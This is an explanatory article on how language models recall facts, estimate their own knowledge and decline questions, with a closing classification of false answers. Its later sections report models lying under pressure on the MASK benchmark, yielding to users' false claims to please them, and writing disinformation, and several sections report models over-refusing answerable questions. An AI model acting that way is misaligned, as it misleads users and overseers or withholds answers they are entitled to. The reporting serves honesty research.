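*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models do not by default think in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that further training can improve this. Training can also improve recall when models answer without reasoning first. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to reward three small models for correct answers, and tested them on facts that were not in the training questions. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters improved from 30% to 46% on Natural Questions. The original models could usually produce the same answers within 256 tries, which suggests that training mostly made existing answers more probable. Training brought no real improvement on SimpleQA, where the models started at 4% to 5%.

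### Did the model already know the fact?

Most people cannot say at once which letter of the alphabet is the seventeenth, but they can find it by counting. They have stored the order of the letters, but not necessarily the fact that Q is the seventeenth. Similarly, the model may have found the tenth king of Nepal by counting through the kings in a stored order, so what Gekhman and colleagues present as priming looks at least partly like inference.

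An encoding test can help to show whether thinking let a model recall a stored fact or work out the answer. If the model can complete a passage about Nepal's tenth king with thinking switched off, it had probably stored the fact, and thinking helped to recall it. If it cannot, it more likely worked the answer out. The test's reliability depends on the passage, which must not list the other nine kings.

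People can reasonably disagree about whether a model knew a fact that was stored in its weights but that it could recall only by thinking. A research tool that can take a minute to answer can use such a fact, but a voice assistant that must reply immediately cannot. Researchers therefore need to specify whether thinking is allowed when they define a knowledge boundary. GPT-5 knew 62% of the WikiProfile facts without thinking, and 84% counting those it knew either with or without thinking. Thinking takes time and costs money, and to use it only where needed, a model would have to recognise which facts it cannot recall directly.

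## Whether a model can tell what it knows

Suppose two models can answer the same 600 questions out of 1,000. One can tell in advance which 400 it will get wrong, while the other answers all 1,000 with equal confidence. They have the same knowledge but differ in boundary awareness, the ability of a model to tell which questions are within its knowledge boundary. Only the first model could save slow thinking for the questions that need it and decline the ones it would get wrong.

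### The known-unknown quadrant

A model may or may not have a fact, and may or may not be aware of which is true. This gives four cases: known knowns, known unknowns, unknown knowns and unknown unknowns. The second word of each name refers to whether the model has the knowledge, and the first to whether it is aware of this. Donald Rumsfeld popularized this style of naming as US Secretary of Defense.

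| | The model has the fact | The model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| It judges this correctly | Known known: it names the Boardwalk and is confident | Known unknown: it says that it doesn't know Kalai's birthday |
| It misjudges this | Unknown known: it can name the Boardwalk but says that it doesn't know | Unknown unknown: it confidently gives a wrong birthday |

Papers that use this quadrant label its axes differently. For Yin and colleagues, who built SelfAware, one axis is the model's capacity to store knowledge and the other is its ability to understand and use knowledge. The second axis covers two abilities. One is using the facts the model has, and Yin and colleagues recommend step-by-step prompting to increase the share it can use. The other is recognising which facts it lacks, and only this ability is awareness.

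Amayuelas and colleagues call the axes awareness and understanding, but their examples are about people. The number of planets in the universe is a known unknown because people are aware that they don't know it. The question may belong in a different category for a particular model. If the model replies with a definite number, it is unaware of a gap that people recognise.

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* maps its four types onto the quadrant, with PAK as known knowns, PSK as unknown knowns, and both MSU and MAU as known unknowns. It leaves unknown unknowns undefined because researchers have seldom studied them. This mapping does not follow from the survey's formulas, which contain only the probabilities of right answers and whether people know the answer, with no measure of what the model believes it knows.

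Facts that don't fit the mapping are easy to find. If a model names the Boardwalk as the place Oasis first played, however the question is worded, the fact is PAK. But the same model might reply "no" when asked whether it knows where Oasis first played, which would make the fact an unknown known. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday after being told to answer only if it knew, which looks like an unknown unknown. The survey attributes confident errors about MSU facts to models being unaware of their boundaries, so its own examples belong in the one case it leaves out.

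The mapping works better for stored facts if we use the axes of Yin and colleagues, because PSK is knowledge that a model has but sometimes fails to use. For facts the model lacks, a tester also has to compare the model's accuracy with its confidence.

### Two ways for a model to assess itself

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested two such measurements on Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Most of these models had only been pretrained, and all are now very old.

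P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "true" when it judges a proposed answer, which here is one of its own. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, which it estimates before proposing any answer.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "the Boardwalk", in half of its samples and "King Tut's" in the other half. With perfect self-assessment, P(True) would be 1 for the Boardwalk and 0 for King Tut's, because it depends only on whether the given answer is correct. P(IK) would be 0.5, because it depends on how often the model answers correctly. P(IK) is more useful for deciding whether to search before answering, because it doesn't require an answer to check.

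Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and was a poor match for the actual share of right answers. With 20 examples, the match was much better. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped. For instance, when the model judged whether James Monroe was the third US president, the prompt also included two of its other answers that named Thomas Jefferson. This helped more with short answers than with computer code or maths problems.

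When a model put the probability that its answer was true, or P(True), above 0.5, the answer was right much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. Even so, models had difficulty judging their own answers. Models of every size could separate right answers from wrong ones more easily when the answers came from small models than when they came from large ones.

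The models also had trouble rejecting every option in a multiple-choice question. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Comparing options evidently takes less self-knowledge than recognising that none of them is right.

P(IK) required training. For each question, the researchers sampled 30 answers at temperature 1. If 20 were right, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" into the training set. They added a new output to the model and trained it to predict the label from the question. For this question, the training loss is

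−20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 20/30 ≈ 0.67, the model's actual success rate.

P(IK) therefore predicts success, which isn't quite the same as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of a model asked to name a composite number from 1 to 100, which could pick at random and be right about three quarters of the time. An accurate P(IK) would be about 0.75, even for a model that couldn't tell composite numbers from primes.

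P(IK) also depends on information in the prompt. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. When the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, it rose to 78%. This is sensible, but a tester who wants to measure only what the weights store has to leave such material out.

### Calibration and discrimination

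A confidence score is calibrated if it agrees with the share of answers that are right. Among answers with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. A common measure of the mismatch, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the differences:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total number.

Discrimination is the power of the score to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

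AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ · P(c_right = c_wrong)

A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

A score can do well on either measure and badly on the other. Yona and colleagues describe a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. The table compares this model with two others that also give 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones.

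| Model | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.6 for all 60 | 0.6 for all 40 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Overconfident | 0.9 for all 60 | 0.8 for all 40 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Two levels | 0.8 for 40, 0.4 for 20 | 0.8 for 10, 0.4 for 30 | 0 | 0.71 |

A user who ignored every answer with confidence below 0.85 would see only right answers from the overconfident model, even though it is badly calibrated. No cut-off works well for the two-level model, although it is perfectly calibrated. Keeping only its more confident answers removes 30 of the 40 errors but also 20 of the 60 right answers.

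Calibration is much easier to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned with human feedback looked badly calibrated on three tests, and that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. But a correction that changes confidence without reordering the answers does not change AUROC.

P(IK) shows the same difference. A 52-billion-parameter model trained to predict its success on trivia questions was well calibrated on new trivia questions. On other kinds of question it was often badly calibrated, usually because it was underconfident, but it could still discriminate to some degree. These are its AUROC values:

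| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A model could get a high AUROC without any insight into itself, by recognising questions that most models find hard. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of the same size on different pretraining data and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions that only A could answer and 0.41 on those that only B could answer. Model B's average was 0.48 on the questions that only B could answer and 0.41 on those that only A could answer. Each model therefore gave a higher average P(IK) to the questions it could answer itself, but only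 by 5 to 7 percentage points.

Ashuach and colleagues later found a similarly small advantage for a model's own activations on factual questions. These scores seem to mostly reflect the general difficulty of a question. That is still useful for deciding when to search, but it won't reveal an unusual gap in one model's training.

### More knowledge or better awareness?

Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more accurate on short factual questions mostly by learning more facts, and that their awareness of what they don't know has improved much less. For example, if a newer model gets 70% of questions right and its predecessor got 40%, the newer model makes half as many errors, even if it is no better at telling which of its answers are wrong.

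Most AUROC values collected from earlier studies were between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. One method, which measures whether repeated answers agree in meaning, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies.

Yona and colleagues simulated a model that declines to answer when its confidence falls below a cut-off. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, 25% of them wrong, and gave them confidence scores that were almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing errors from 25% to 5% of all questions meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss would still be about 28%, and it would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or above.

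The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would answer 360 correctly and 50 incorrectly, so about 12% of the answers a user sees would still be wrong. Under the simulation's assumptions, reducing that 12% to 5% would mean discarding roughly 97% of the correct answers. The 97% figure depends heavily on how many errors have very high confidence, which may differ in real models.

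The test results that Yona and colleagues cite are consistent with this. On SimpleQA-Verified, most leading models answered nearly every question and made many errors. Models that made fewer errors generally did so by declining more questions, including some they would have answered correctly. In another study, models trained to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules didn't learn to confess to hallucinations.

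This is good evidence that awareness is limited, but weaker evidence that it has barely improved, because the AUROC values come from different tasks and methods, and some of the models are old. To show a lack of progress, researchers would need to apply the same measure to several generations of models, on questions of comparable difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues found that discrimination did improve with model size, at least when they tested P(IK) on unfamiliar kinds of question.

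Yona and colleagues also consider the reply that models represent what is true and that researchers need better classifiers to find it. The hidden knowledge reported in *Inside-Out* supports this reply, since a classifier on the activations ranked answers better than any external score did. But ranking answers to one question is easier than deciding which questions to decline. A model that declined whenever the classifier's probability was below 0.5 would have withheld the right answer about the Volvo B58, even though the classifier ranked it first.

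Yona and colleagues doubt that a single representation of truth covers the huge number of rarely mentioned facts, and they point to classifiers that fail on new data. Some errors may also leave no detectable signal. If the training text repeatedly included the false claim that Oasis made their debut at King Tut's, the model's internal state might look the same as for a true fact. A better classifier could help with facts the model has never learned or has learned only weakly, but probably not with falsehoods it has learned well. Yona and colleagues therefore suggest that models should at least report their uncertainty honestly.

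### Familiar names and missing facts

A researcher can read a confidence score from a model even if the model never uses it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes a game that tests whether a model uses its confidence. An earlier test shows which questions the model tends to get wrong, and in the game it can either answer each question itself or delegate it. If the model has an internal sense of confidence and can act on it, it should be more likely to delegate the questions it tends to get wrong.

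Other researchers look for the mechanism inside the model. Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active when the model read the name of an athlete or a film it knew facts about, and others were active when it did not recognise the name.

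Ferrando and colleagues could make a chat model refuse questions about people it knew, or invent details about people it didn't, by artificially strengthening these features. The features for unfamiliar names disrupted the parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about a name. The researchers had found the features in the model before it was fine-tuned for chat, so fine-tuning seems to have put an existing mechanism to a new use. This fits Srinivas and colleagues' finding that Pythia models, which had no such fine-tuning, invented details about unfamiliar names.

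Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks a question, so Claude declines by default unless features for familiar names switch them off. Claude answered correctly when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined the same question about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise. When the researchers activated the features for known names, Claude said that Batkin played chess.

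The mechanism can fail when Claude recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. It knew enough about Karpathy to switch off the default refusal, but apparently not enough about his papers to name one, so it produced a plausible guess.

| | The model has the fact | The model lacks the fact |
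|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | Right answer | False answer |
| Unfamiliar name | Needless refusal | Justified refusal |

Familiarity with a name is a reasonable cue that a model knows the answer to a question about it, because a model has usually stored more facts about names it met often in training. But familiarity with the name doesn't guarantee knowledge of a particular fact. A model may be very familiar with Oasis and still not know who worked the lights at their first gig.

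Suppose a model can answer 90 of 100 questions about familiar names and 10 of 100 about unfamiliar ones, and it answers every question about a familiar name and declines the rest. It gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, all about familiar names. Used as a confidence score, familiarity has an AUROC of 0.9 across all 200 questions. On the 100 questions about familiar names, its AUROC is 0.5, because every question gets the same score. A model's confidence scores can therefore seem to track what it knows on a test that mixes famous and obscure names, yet separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance on difficult questions about famous people.

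The work on Claude traced only a small number of prompts in detail, so it doesn't show how many of the model's errors arise this way. Errors may also have other causes, such as a widespread misconception in the training text.

### An early push to answer

Some questions have no answer, whether or not the model recognises the names in them. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to answer such questions. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, including Known-Unknown Questions.

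Nguyen and colleagues compared the model's raw scores z for two possible first tokens: the best one for beginning an answer, c, and the best one for beginning a reply such as "I don't know", a:

Δ = z_c − z_a

The sign of the margin Δ correctly predicted whether the model would answer (positive) or decline (negative) 97.6% of the time. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The models had some information that these questions were unanswerable but answered anyway.

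Each layer of the network adds its output to a running total, so the researchers could calculate how much each component contributed to Δ. In a typical model, about 5% of the components mattered most for whether the model answered or declined. Components that pushed the model towards answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that pushed it towards declining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

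This account is probably too simple. When Nguyen and colleagues disabled the components they had labelled as favouring an answer, the models became more likely to answer, not less. As well as pushing the model towards answering, these components seem to help it tell the two kinds of question apart.

Moderately strengthening the components that favour declining cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 30% to 20%, but it also raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32% to 42%. A small network trained on the contributions of the separate components raised the share of correct decisions by 12 percentage points and cut refusals of answerable questions from 32% to 13%.

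That improvement gives some hope that better classifiers can find more of the signal. However, Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. An unanswerable question often contains a clue, such as a reference to the distant future, and the models that Ren and colleagues tested were better at spotting unanswerable questions than at recognising gaps in their own knowledge. A classifier that detects questions about the future would not have stopped Claude from giving Karpathy the wrong paper.

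### Does confidence control whether a model declines?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, used 1,000 answerable questions from SimpleQA, converted to multiple choice with four options. In the first round, models had to choose an option, and the researchers recorded the probability of that option as the model's confidence. In the second round, models could also decline to answer.

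GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second. It was a much better predictor than a question's difficulty or topic. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at about 77% confidence, and the change from one to the other was gradual. But confidence alone explained only a modest part of its choices (a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

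Declining did not make GPT-4o much more reliable. The numbers below are for all 1,000 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 637 | 363 | 0 | 64% |
| May decline | 300 | 134 | 566 | 69% |

When GPT-4o could decline questions, it gave 53% fewer right answers and 63% fewer wrong ones. Declining the same number at random would have reduced both by 57%. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of these questions, so it could have made far better choices about which to decline. The prompt may be part of the problem, because it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, though all of them did, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

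To test whether confidence causes a model to answer or decline, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They averaged its activations on 25 questions where it was confident and on 25 where it was not, then took the difference. They shifted its activations on 500 other questions by adding or subtracting this difference. Gemma declined to answer 28% of the questions without intervention, 67% when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and 7% when they raised it as far as they could.

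It is less certain that Kumaran and colleagues changed confidence itself. They defined a confident case as one where the model strongly preferred its best answer to declining, so the difference between the averages may represent a tendency to answer as well as confidence in the answer. They attribute 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence, but they measure these shifts by comparing the probabilities of answering and declining, which is almost the same as measuring the decision.

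The first-round results avoid this problem, because the models had no option to decline when the researchers measured their confidence. In another experiment, the researchers told models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold T, and varied T. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline was about

T = 1.80 · confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of about 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have answered at any threshold below 80%, so GPT-4o used its confidence but was much too cautious.

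The models' stated confidence also helped to predict when they would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities, although it was worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Models thus seem to use more than one internal signal to decide whether to answer, and not always the most accurate ones.

For Gemma, none of the signals was very accurate. The probabilities of its answers had an AUROC of 0.62, and classifiers trained on its activations just before the answer reached only 0.59. Other kinds of classifier might be more accurate, since Kumaran and colleagues tried only linear ones at this position. With its confidence at the lowest setting, Gemma answered 34% of the questions and got 59% of those right. At the highest setting, it answered 93% and got 54% right. About half of the additional answers were right, so the lowest setting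 had prevented about as many right answers as wrong ones.

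## False answers sorted by what the model knew

A chatbot that says Oasis first played at King Tut's has given a false answer, whether or not it knew the right one. To decide whether it was ignorant, failed to recall the answer or was dishonest, a tester first has to choose a definition of knowing. If knowing a fact means giving the right answer whenever someone asks a plain, neutral question about it, false answers fall into five kinds. Only some of these are dishonest, though all are untruthful.

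| Kind of false answer | What a tester finds | Is the model honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No neutral question gets the right answer | Yes, unless it presents a guess as certain |
| Error despite knowledge | Neutral questions get the right answer, but this prompt does not | Usually, with the same exception |
| Misled by the prompt | The model is right until the prompt contains a falsehood | Yes if the falsehood persuades it, no if it only plays along |
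| Repeated misconception | Every question gets the same popular but false answer | Yes |
| Internal contradiction | The model tells someone the opposite of its own settled answer | No |

The kinds overlap. For example, a model that a prompt misleads may also have made an error despite knowledge.

### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, sorted the errors of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They put questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions to each model six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at temperature 0.5. If the right answer never appeared, they attributed the error to ignorance. If it appeared all six times, they counted the question as a case of high knowledge and asked it again in four new settings:

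- **Truthful:** an instruction to give entirely factual answers.
- **Persona:** a request for help in the voice of an invented person.
- **Alice-Bob:** a story, with spelling mistakes, in which Bob must answer test questions. Bob is the weaker of two students and needs only half marks to pass.
- **Snowballing:** three other questions with wrong answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H.

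They then started the prompt with a sentence asking for factual and precise answers regardless of any problems in the text, and checked how many errors this corrected. The ranges below cover the three models, and those in the last two columns also cover both sets of questions.

| Setting | Errors on high-knowledge TriviaQA questions | Errors on high-knowledge Natural Questions | Errors despite knowledge repaired | Errors from ignorance repaired |
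|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4–5% | 8–12% | 17–34% | 2% |
| Persona | 4–6% | 9–13% | 21–35% | 2–3% |
| Alice-Bob | 4–6% | 9–14% | 17–28% | 1–2% |
| Snowballing | 11–18% | 16–24% | 9–51% | 1–3% |

Even the truthful setting, which was the mildest, caused errors. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox in this setting. Simhi and colleagues conclude that a model should consult an outside source or abstain when it lacks a fact, but that a better prompt may be enough when it has the fact.

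The difference in repair rates supports this conclusion, but the request for accuracy may not have caused the repairs. The truthful setting already contained a very similar request, and repeating it still repaired 17% to 34% of the errors. Perhaps almost any change to the prompt would restore some answers that the model normally gets right. A control with an irrelevant extra sentence would help to test this.

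The error rates may also be somewhat too high. The program checked for an exact match to the expected answer, so it could mark a correct answer wrong because it was written differently. In later work, the same group removed such cases with deliberately strict filters, which discarded 10% to 45% of the apparent errors. The new settings also differed from the neutral prompt in more than wording. For instance, the truthful setting included one solved example instead of three.

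The experiment leaves out facts that a model got right in one to five of the six tries. If each try has an independent 50% chance of success, the fact will be left out about 97% of the time. Facts that a model gets right only some of the time can be common. Among the training questions that Gekhman and colleagues sorted, 42% were MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown. A wrong answer about one of these facts is neither simply ignorance nor simply an error despite knowledge.

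At the two ends of the range, a classifier could partly tell from a model's activations whether an answer was right, an error despite knowledge or an error from ignorance. It classified 60% to 70% of cases correctly in the snowballing setting and about half in the others, compared with 33% for guessing. The errors also varied between models. Any two models had about 80% of their combined high-knowledge TriviaQA questions in common, but among questions that both knew, they shared only 10% to 36% of their errors. The questions one model gets wrong are therefore a poor guide to which ones another will get wrong.

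### Confident errors about known facts

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models are often confident when they get a familiar fact wrong. They used the Alice-Bob story and a new setting in which a child asks for help with a school project. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and how far repeated answers agreed in meaning. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors despite knowledge fell on the confident side of the cut-off.

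Any imperfect measure of certainty will rate some wrong answers as certain, so the existence of confident errors is unsurprising. It is more informative that they recurred on the same questions. The two settings shared 7% to 36% of their combined confident errors, compared with 2% to 13% for random selections of errors of the same size. Fine-tuning for chat made the problem worse. In the child setting, about a fifth of the original Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the chat version's errors had one of at least 0.9. A system that declines to answer only when the model is unsure would let these errors through.

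The Alice-Bob results may be weaker evidence about a model's knowledge than the results from the child setting. A pretrained model continues text, and a wrong answer is a sensible continuation of a story about a student who barely passes. The model may be right about how Bob would answer and have no false belief about the world. The same is true of snowballing, where a list of wrong answers suggests that another will follow.

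A model overstates its confidence when it states a guess as plain fact, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. If it is nearly certain of a wrong answer, stating that answer just as flatly does not overstate its confidence. A false answer given out of ignorance can therefore be mildly dishonest in a way that a confident error about a known fact is not.

### Errors that start in the prompt

False or irrelevant material in a prompt can mislead a model. According to *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, irrelevant material does more harm when its meaning is close to the subject of the question. For example, a paragraph about the night Oasis were discovered at King Tut's could push a model towards the wrong venue even if every sentence in it is true.

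WXXI News' *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem* (2026) describes a test of how chatbots respond to false claims in the prompt. Ashique KhudaBukhsh and other researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology had Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini write true and false claims, then had each model check the claims. Finally, a user insisted that the false ones were true. Gemini and DeepSeek gave in more readily, while Claude was more resistant. KhudaBukhsh suggests that, to please the user, a model may go along with a claim it had just identified as false.

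A model that agrees with a user's false claim is dishonest if it is playing along, but only wrong if the user has persuaded it. To tell which happened, it is better to stay in the same conversation, remove the model's reason to please the user, and ask whether its earlier statement was true. Asking the question again in a new conversation doesn't separate the two cases, because that removes the user's arguments as well as the pressure to agree. Confidence is another clue. GPT-3.5-turbo was highly confident in the wrong answers it gave after reading false evidence, which looks more like persuasion than flattery.

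### Misconceptions that a model has learned

Sometimes the false claim comes from the training text. Many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and a model trained on what people write may learn this as readily as it learns that Paris is the capital of France. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA to measure how often models repeat such falsehoods. *The MASK Benchmark* recounts that larger models at first did worse on it because they repeated popular misconceptions more often. The trend later reversed as models grew larger still.

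The early result makes sense because pretraining rewards accurate prediction of the training text. If a misconception is more common in that text than its correction, a model that predicts the text better will repeat the misconception more. This is a failure of truthfulness rather than honesty, because the model outputs what it has learned to treat as true.

This verdict assumes that the model has learned only the misconception. If it also gives the correct answer when someone asks what medical studies have found, the false answer may be an error despite knowledge. A TruthfulQA score doesn't separate these cases, and newer models may score higher only because they have learned more corrections. *The MASK Benchmark* criticizes developers for treating such scores as evidence of honesty. It cites Anthropic, which in 2023 described its honesty evaluations as tests of whether a model gives accurate,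 factual information.

### Statements that contradict the model's own answer

MASK is designed to keep lying and inaccuracy apart. Its 1,500 scenarios, 1,000 of them public, each concern a claim that researchers can check, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. For most scenarios, the test runs as follows:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement. The answer is the model's statement, S.
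2. In separate neutral prompts, the tester asks the model about the claim three times. For yes-or-no claims, the tester also asks two related questions. If all the answers fit together, they give the model's belief, B. If they don't, the model has no belief for the purposes of the test.
3. Another language model works out which version of the claim S and B each support, and a program compares them. If S differs from B, the model has lied. If B differs from the truth, it is inaccurate.

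The pressure prompts avoid phrases such as "new evidence suggests", which might change the model's belief instead of pushing it to lie. When people labelled 150 examples, their verdicts on lying matched the automatic ones 86% of the time.

In the original 2025 results, Grok 2 lied in 63% of scenarios, GPT-4o in 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

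The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), so evasive answers and cases without a belief count the same as honest answers. Suppose a model lies in 40 of 100 scenarios, is openly honest in 30, evades in 10 and has no belief in 20. Its score is 60%, but it lied in half of the 80 scenarios where it had a belief. A model can therefore score higher by knowing less. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard that uses the 500 private scenarios, reports that evasive and no-belief cases make up roughly 25% to 35% of the total. *The MASK Benchmark* also found that larger models had consistent beliefs more often, which gave them more opportunities to lie and may account for part of the fall in honesty.

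Newer results vary enormously between models:

- Scores on the leaderboard run from about 96% to 42%. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking scores 95%, and Mistral Medium 3 scores 43%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72% without thinking and 82% with it.
- The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the coding model of its title a score of about 45%, similar to most of the models it was compared with, but gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reached 88%.
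- *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's replication, covers seven newer models. Most fit the old pattern, but two were far more honest than their training compute would predict and were also among the most accurate.
- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often obeys system prompts that ask it to assert something it knows to be false, if it judges the falsehood to be fairly harmless.

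More capable models don't necessarily lie more, and a developer's newer model can be less honest than its older ones. Training choices seem to matter more than model size.

MASK also measures more than lying to the person who asks. In about a third of the private scenarios, the model has to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or write disinformation. A model that agrees is helping its user deceive somebody else. MASK counts this as lying because the eventual audience may believe the text, but the behaviour could also come from a habit of following instructions. In another 27% of scenarios, the relevant facts are in the prompt, so they test honesty about what the model has just read and have little to do with the knowledge in its weights.

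### One wrong answer under three definitions

A hypothetical new model is asked where Oasis played their first gig. It answers "King Tut's" all six times, though nothing in the prompt misleads it. A tester then gives it a passage about the band's early days in Manchester that breaks off just before naming the venue, and the model continues with "the Boardwalk". The tester also trains a classifier on the model's activations, and the classifier ranks the Boardwalk above King Tut's.

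| A model knows a fact if it | Result | Verdict on "King Tut's" | What the developer might try |
|---|---|---|---|
| produces the right answer when asked | Wrong in six tries out of six | Ignorance | Train on more text about Manchester clubs, or let the model search |
| has stored the fact | Completes the passage correctly | Failed recall | Let the model think before it answers |
| ranks the right answer above wrong ones | The classifier prefers the Boardwalk | It knew better, so it may have been dishonest | Look for an instruction or reward that favours King Tut's |

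The model and its answer are the same in every row, but the definition changes, and so does the proposed remedy. A developer who uses the first row's definition may buy training data the model doesn't need, while one who uses the last row's may look for a motive that doesn't exist.

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* gives more careful formulas, but they don't determine which texts count as wordings of a question, so the tester still has to choose. If the tester accepts the unfinished passage as a wording, the venue is prompt-sensitive known knowledge. If the tester rejects it and every other wording fails, the venue is model-specific unknown knowledge.

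### Does recognising the right answer make a wrong one dishonest?

Honesty depends on what a speaker believes while speaking, so being able to recognise the right answer later doesn't establish that an earlier wrong answer was dishonest. The verdict in the last row assumes that it does. If a pub quiz contestant said "King Tut's", then recognised the right answer, the Boardwalk, in a list of options, people would call it a lapse of memory.

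Ranking is also a weak form of knowledge, since a classifier can rank an answer first and still rate it more likely wrong than right, as with the Volvo B58. And if a high rank were enough, the same false answer could count as an honest mistake under one classifier and a lie under a better one, even though the model hadn't changed.

MASK's procedure would not count the imaginary model's answer as a lie either. The tester would ask the neutral question three times and get "King Tut's" each time. If the model's answers to related questions were consistent with that answer, its belief would be "King Tut's". Its statement would match its belief, so the model would be honest but inaccurate. If the related answers conflicted, the model would have no belief, and MASK would again record no lie.

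*HACK*, a later paper from Simhi's group, makes a stronger claim than the one about recognition. It calls answers "dishonest" when they don't match a model's internal knowledge. Its models had consistently given the right answer in neutral prompts, so their false answers did contradict their usual ones. Changing the activations corrected up to 22% of errors made despite knowledge and less than 8% of errors made from ignorance, which is evidence that the fact was available when the model knew it but answered wrongly.

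Under the definition in *The MASK Benchmark*, a contradiction is a lie only if the model also intends to make someone believe the false statement. MASK doesn't measure intent directly, but its scenarios give the model a reason to mislead. Llama's prompt gave it no such reason to name the Arctic fox, since it included an instruction to be factual, so "error despite knowledge" describes this case better than "dishonesty".

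The evidence would be much stronger if the model gave the false answer only when it had an incentive to. Suppose a model names the Boardwalk in every neutral conversation but names King Tut's whenever a company has instructed it to promote the Glasgow club. If it also writes in its reasoning that the true answer is the Boardwalk, "lie" is a fair description. Without such signs, researchers have no reliable way to detect a lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report in *Did you lie?* that many models trained to test lie detectors did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. They therefore trained 13 reasoning models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the models' written reasoning.

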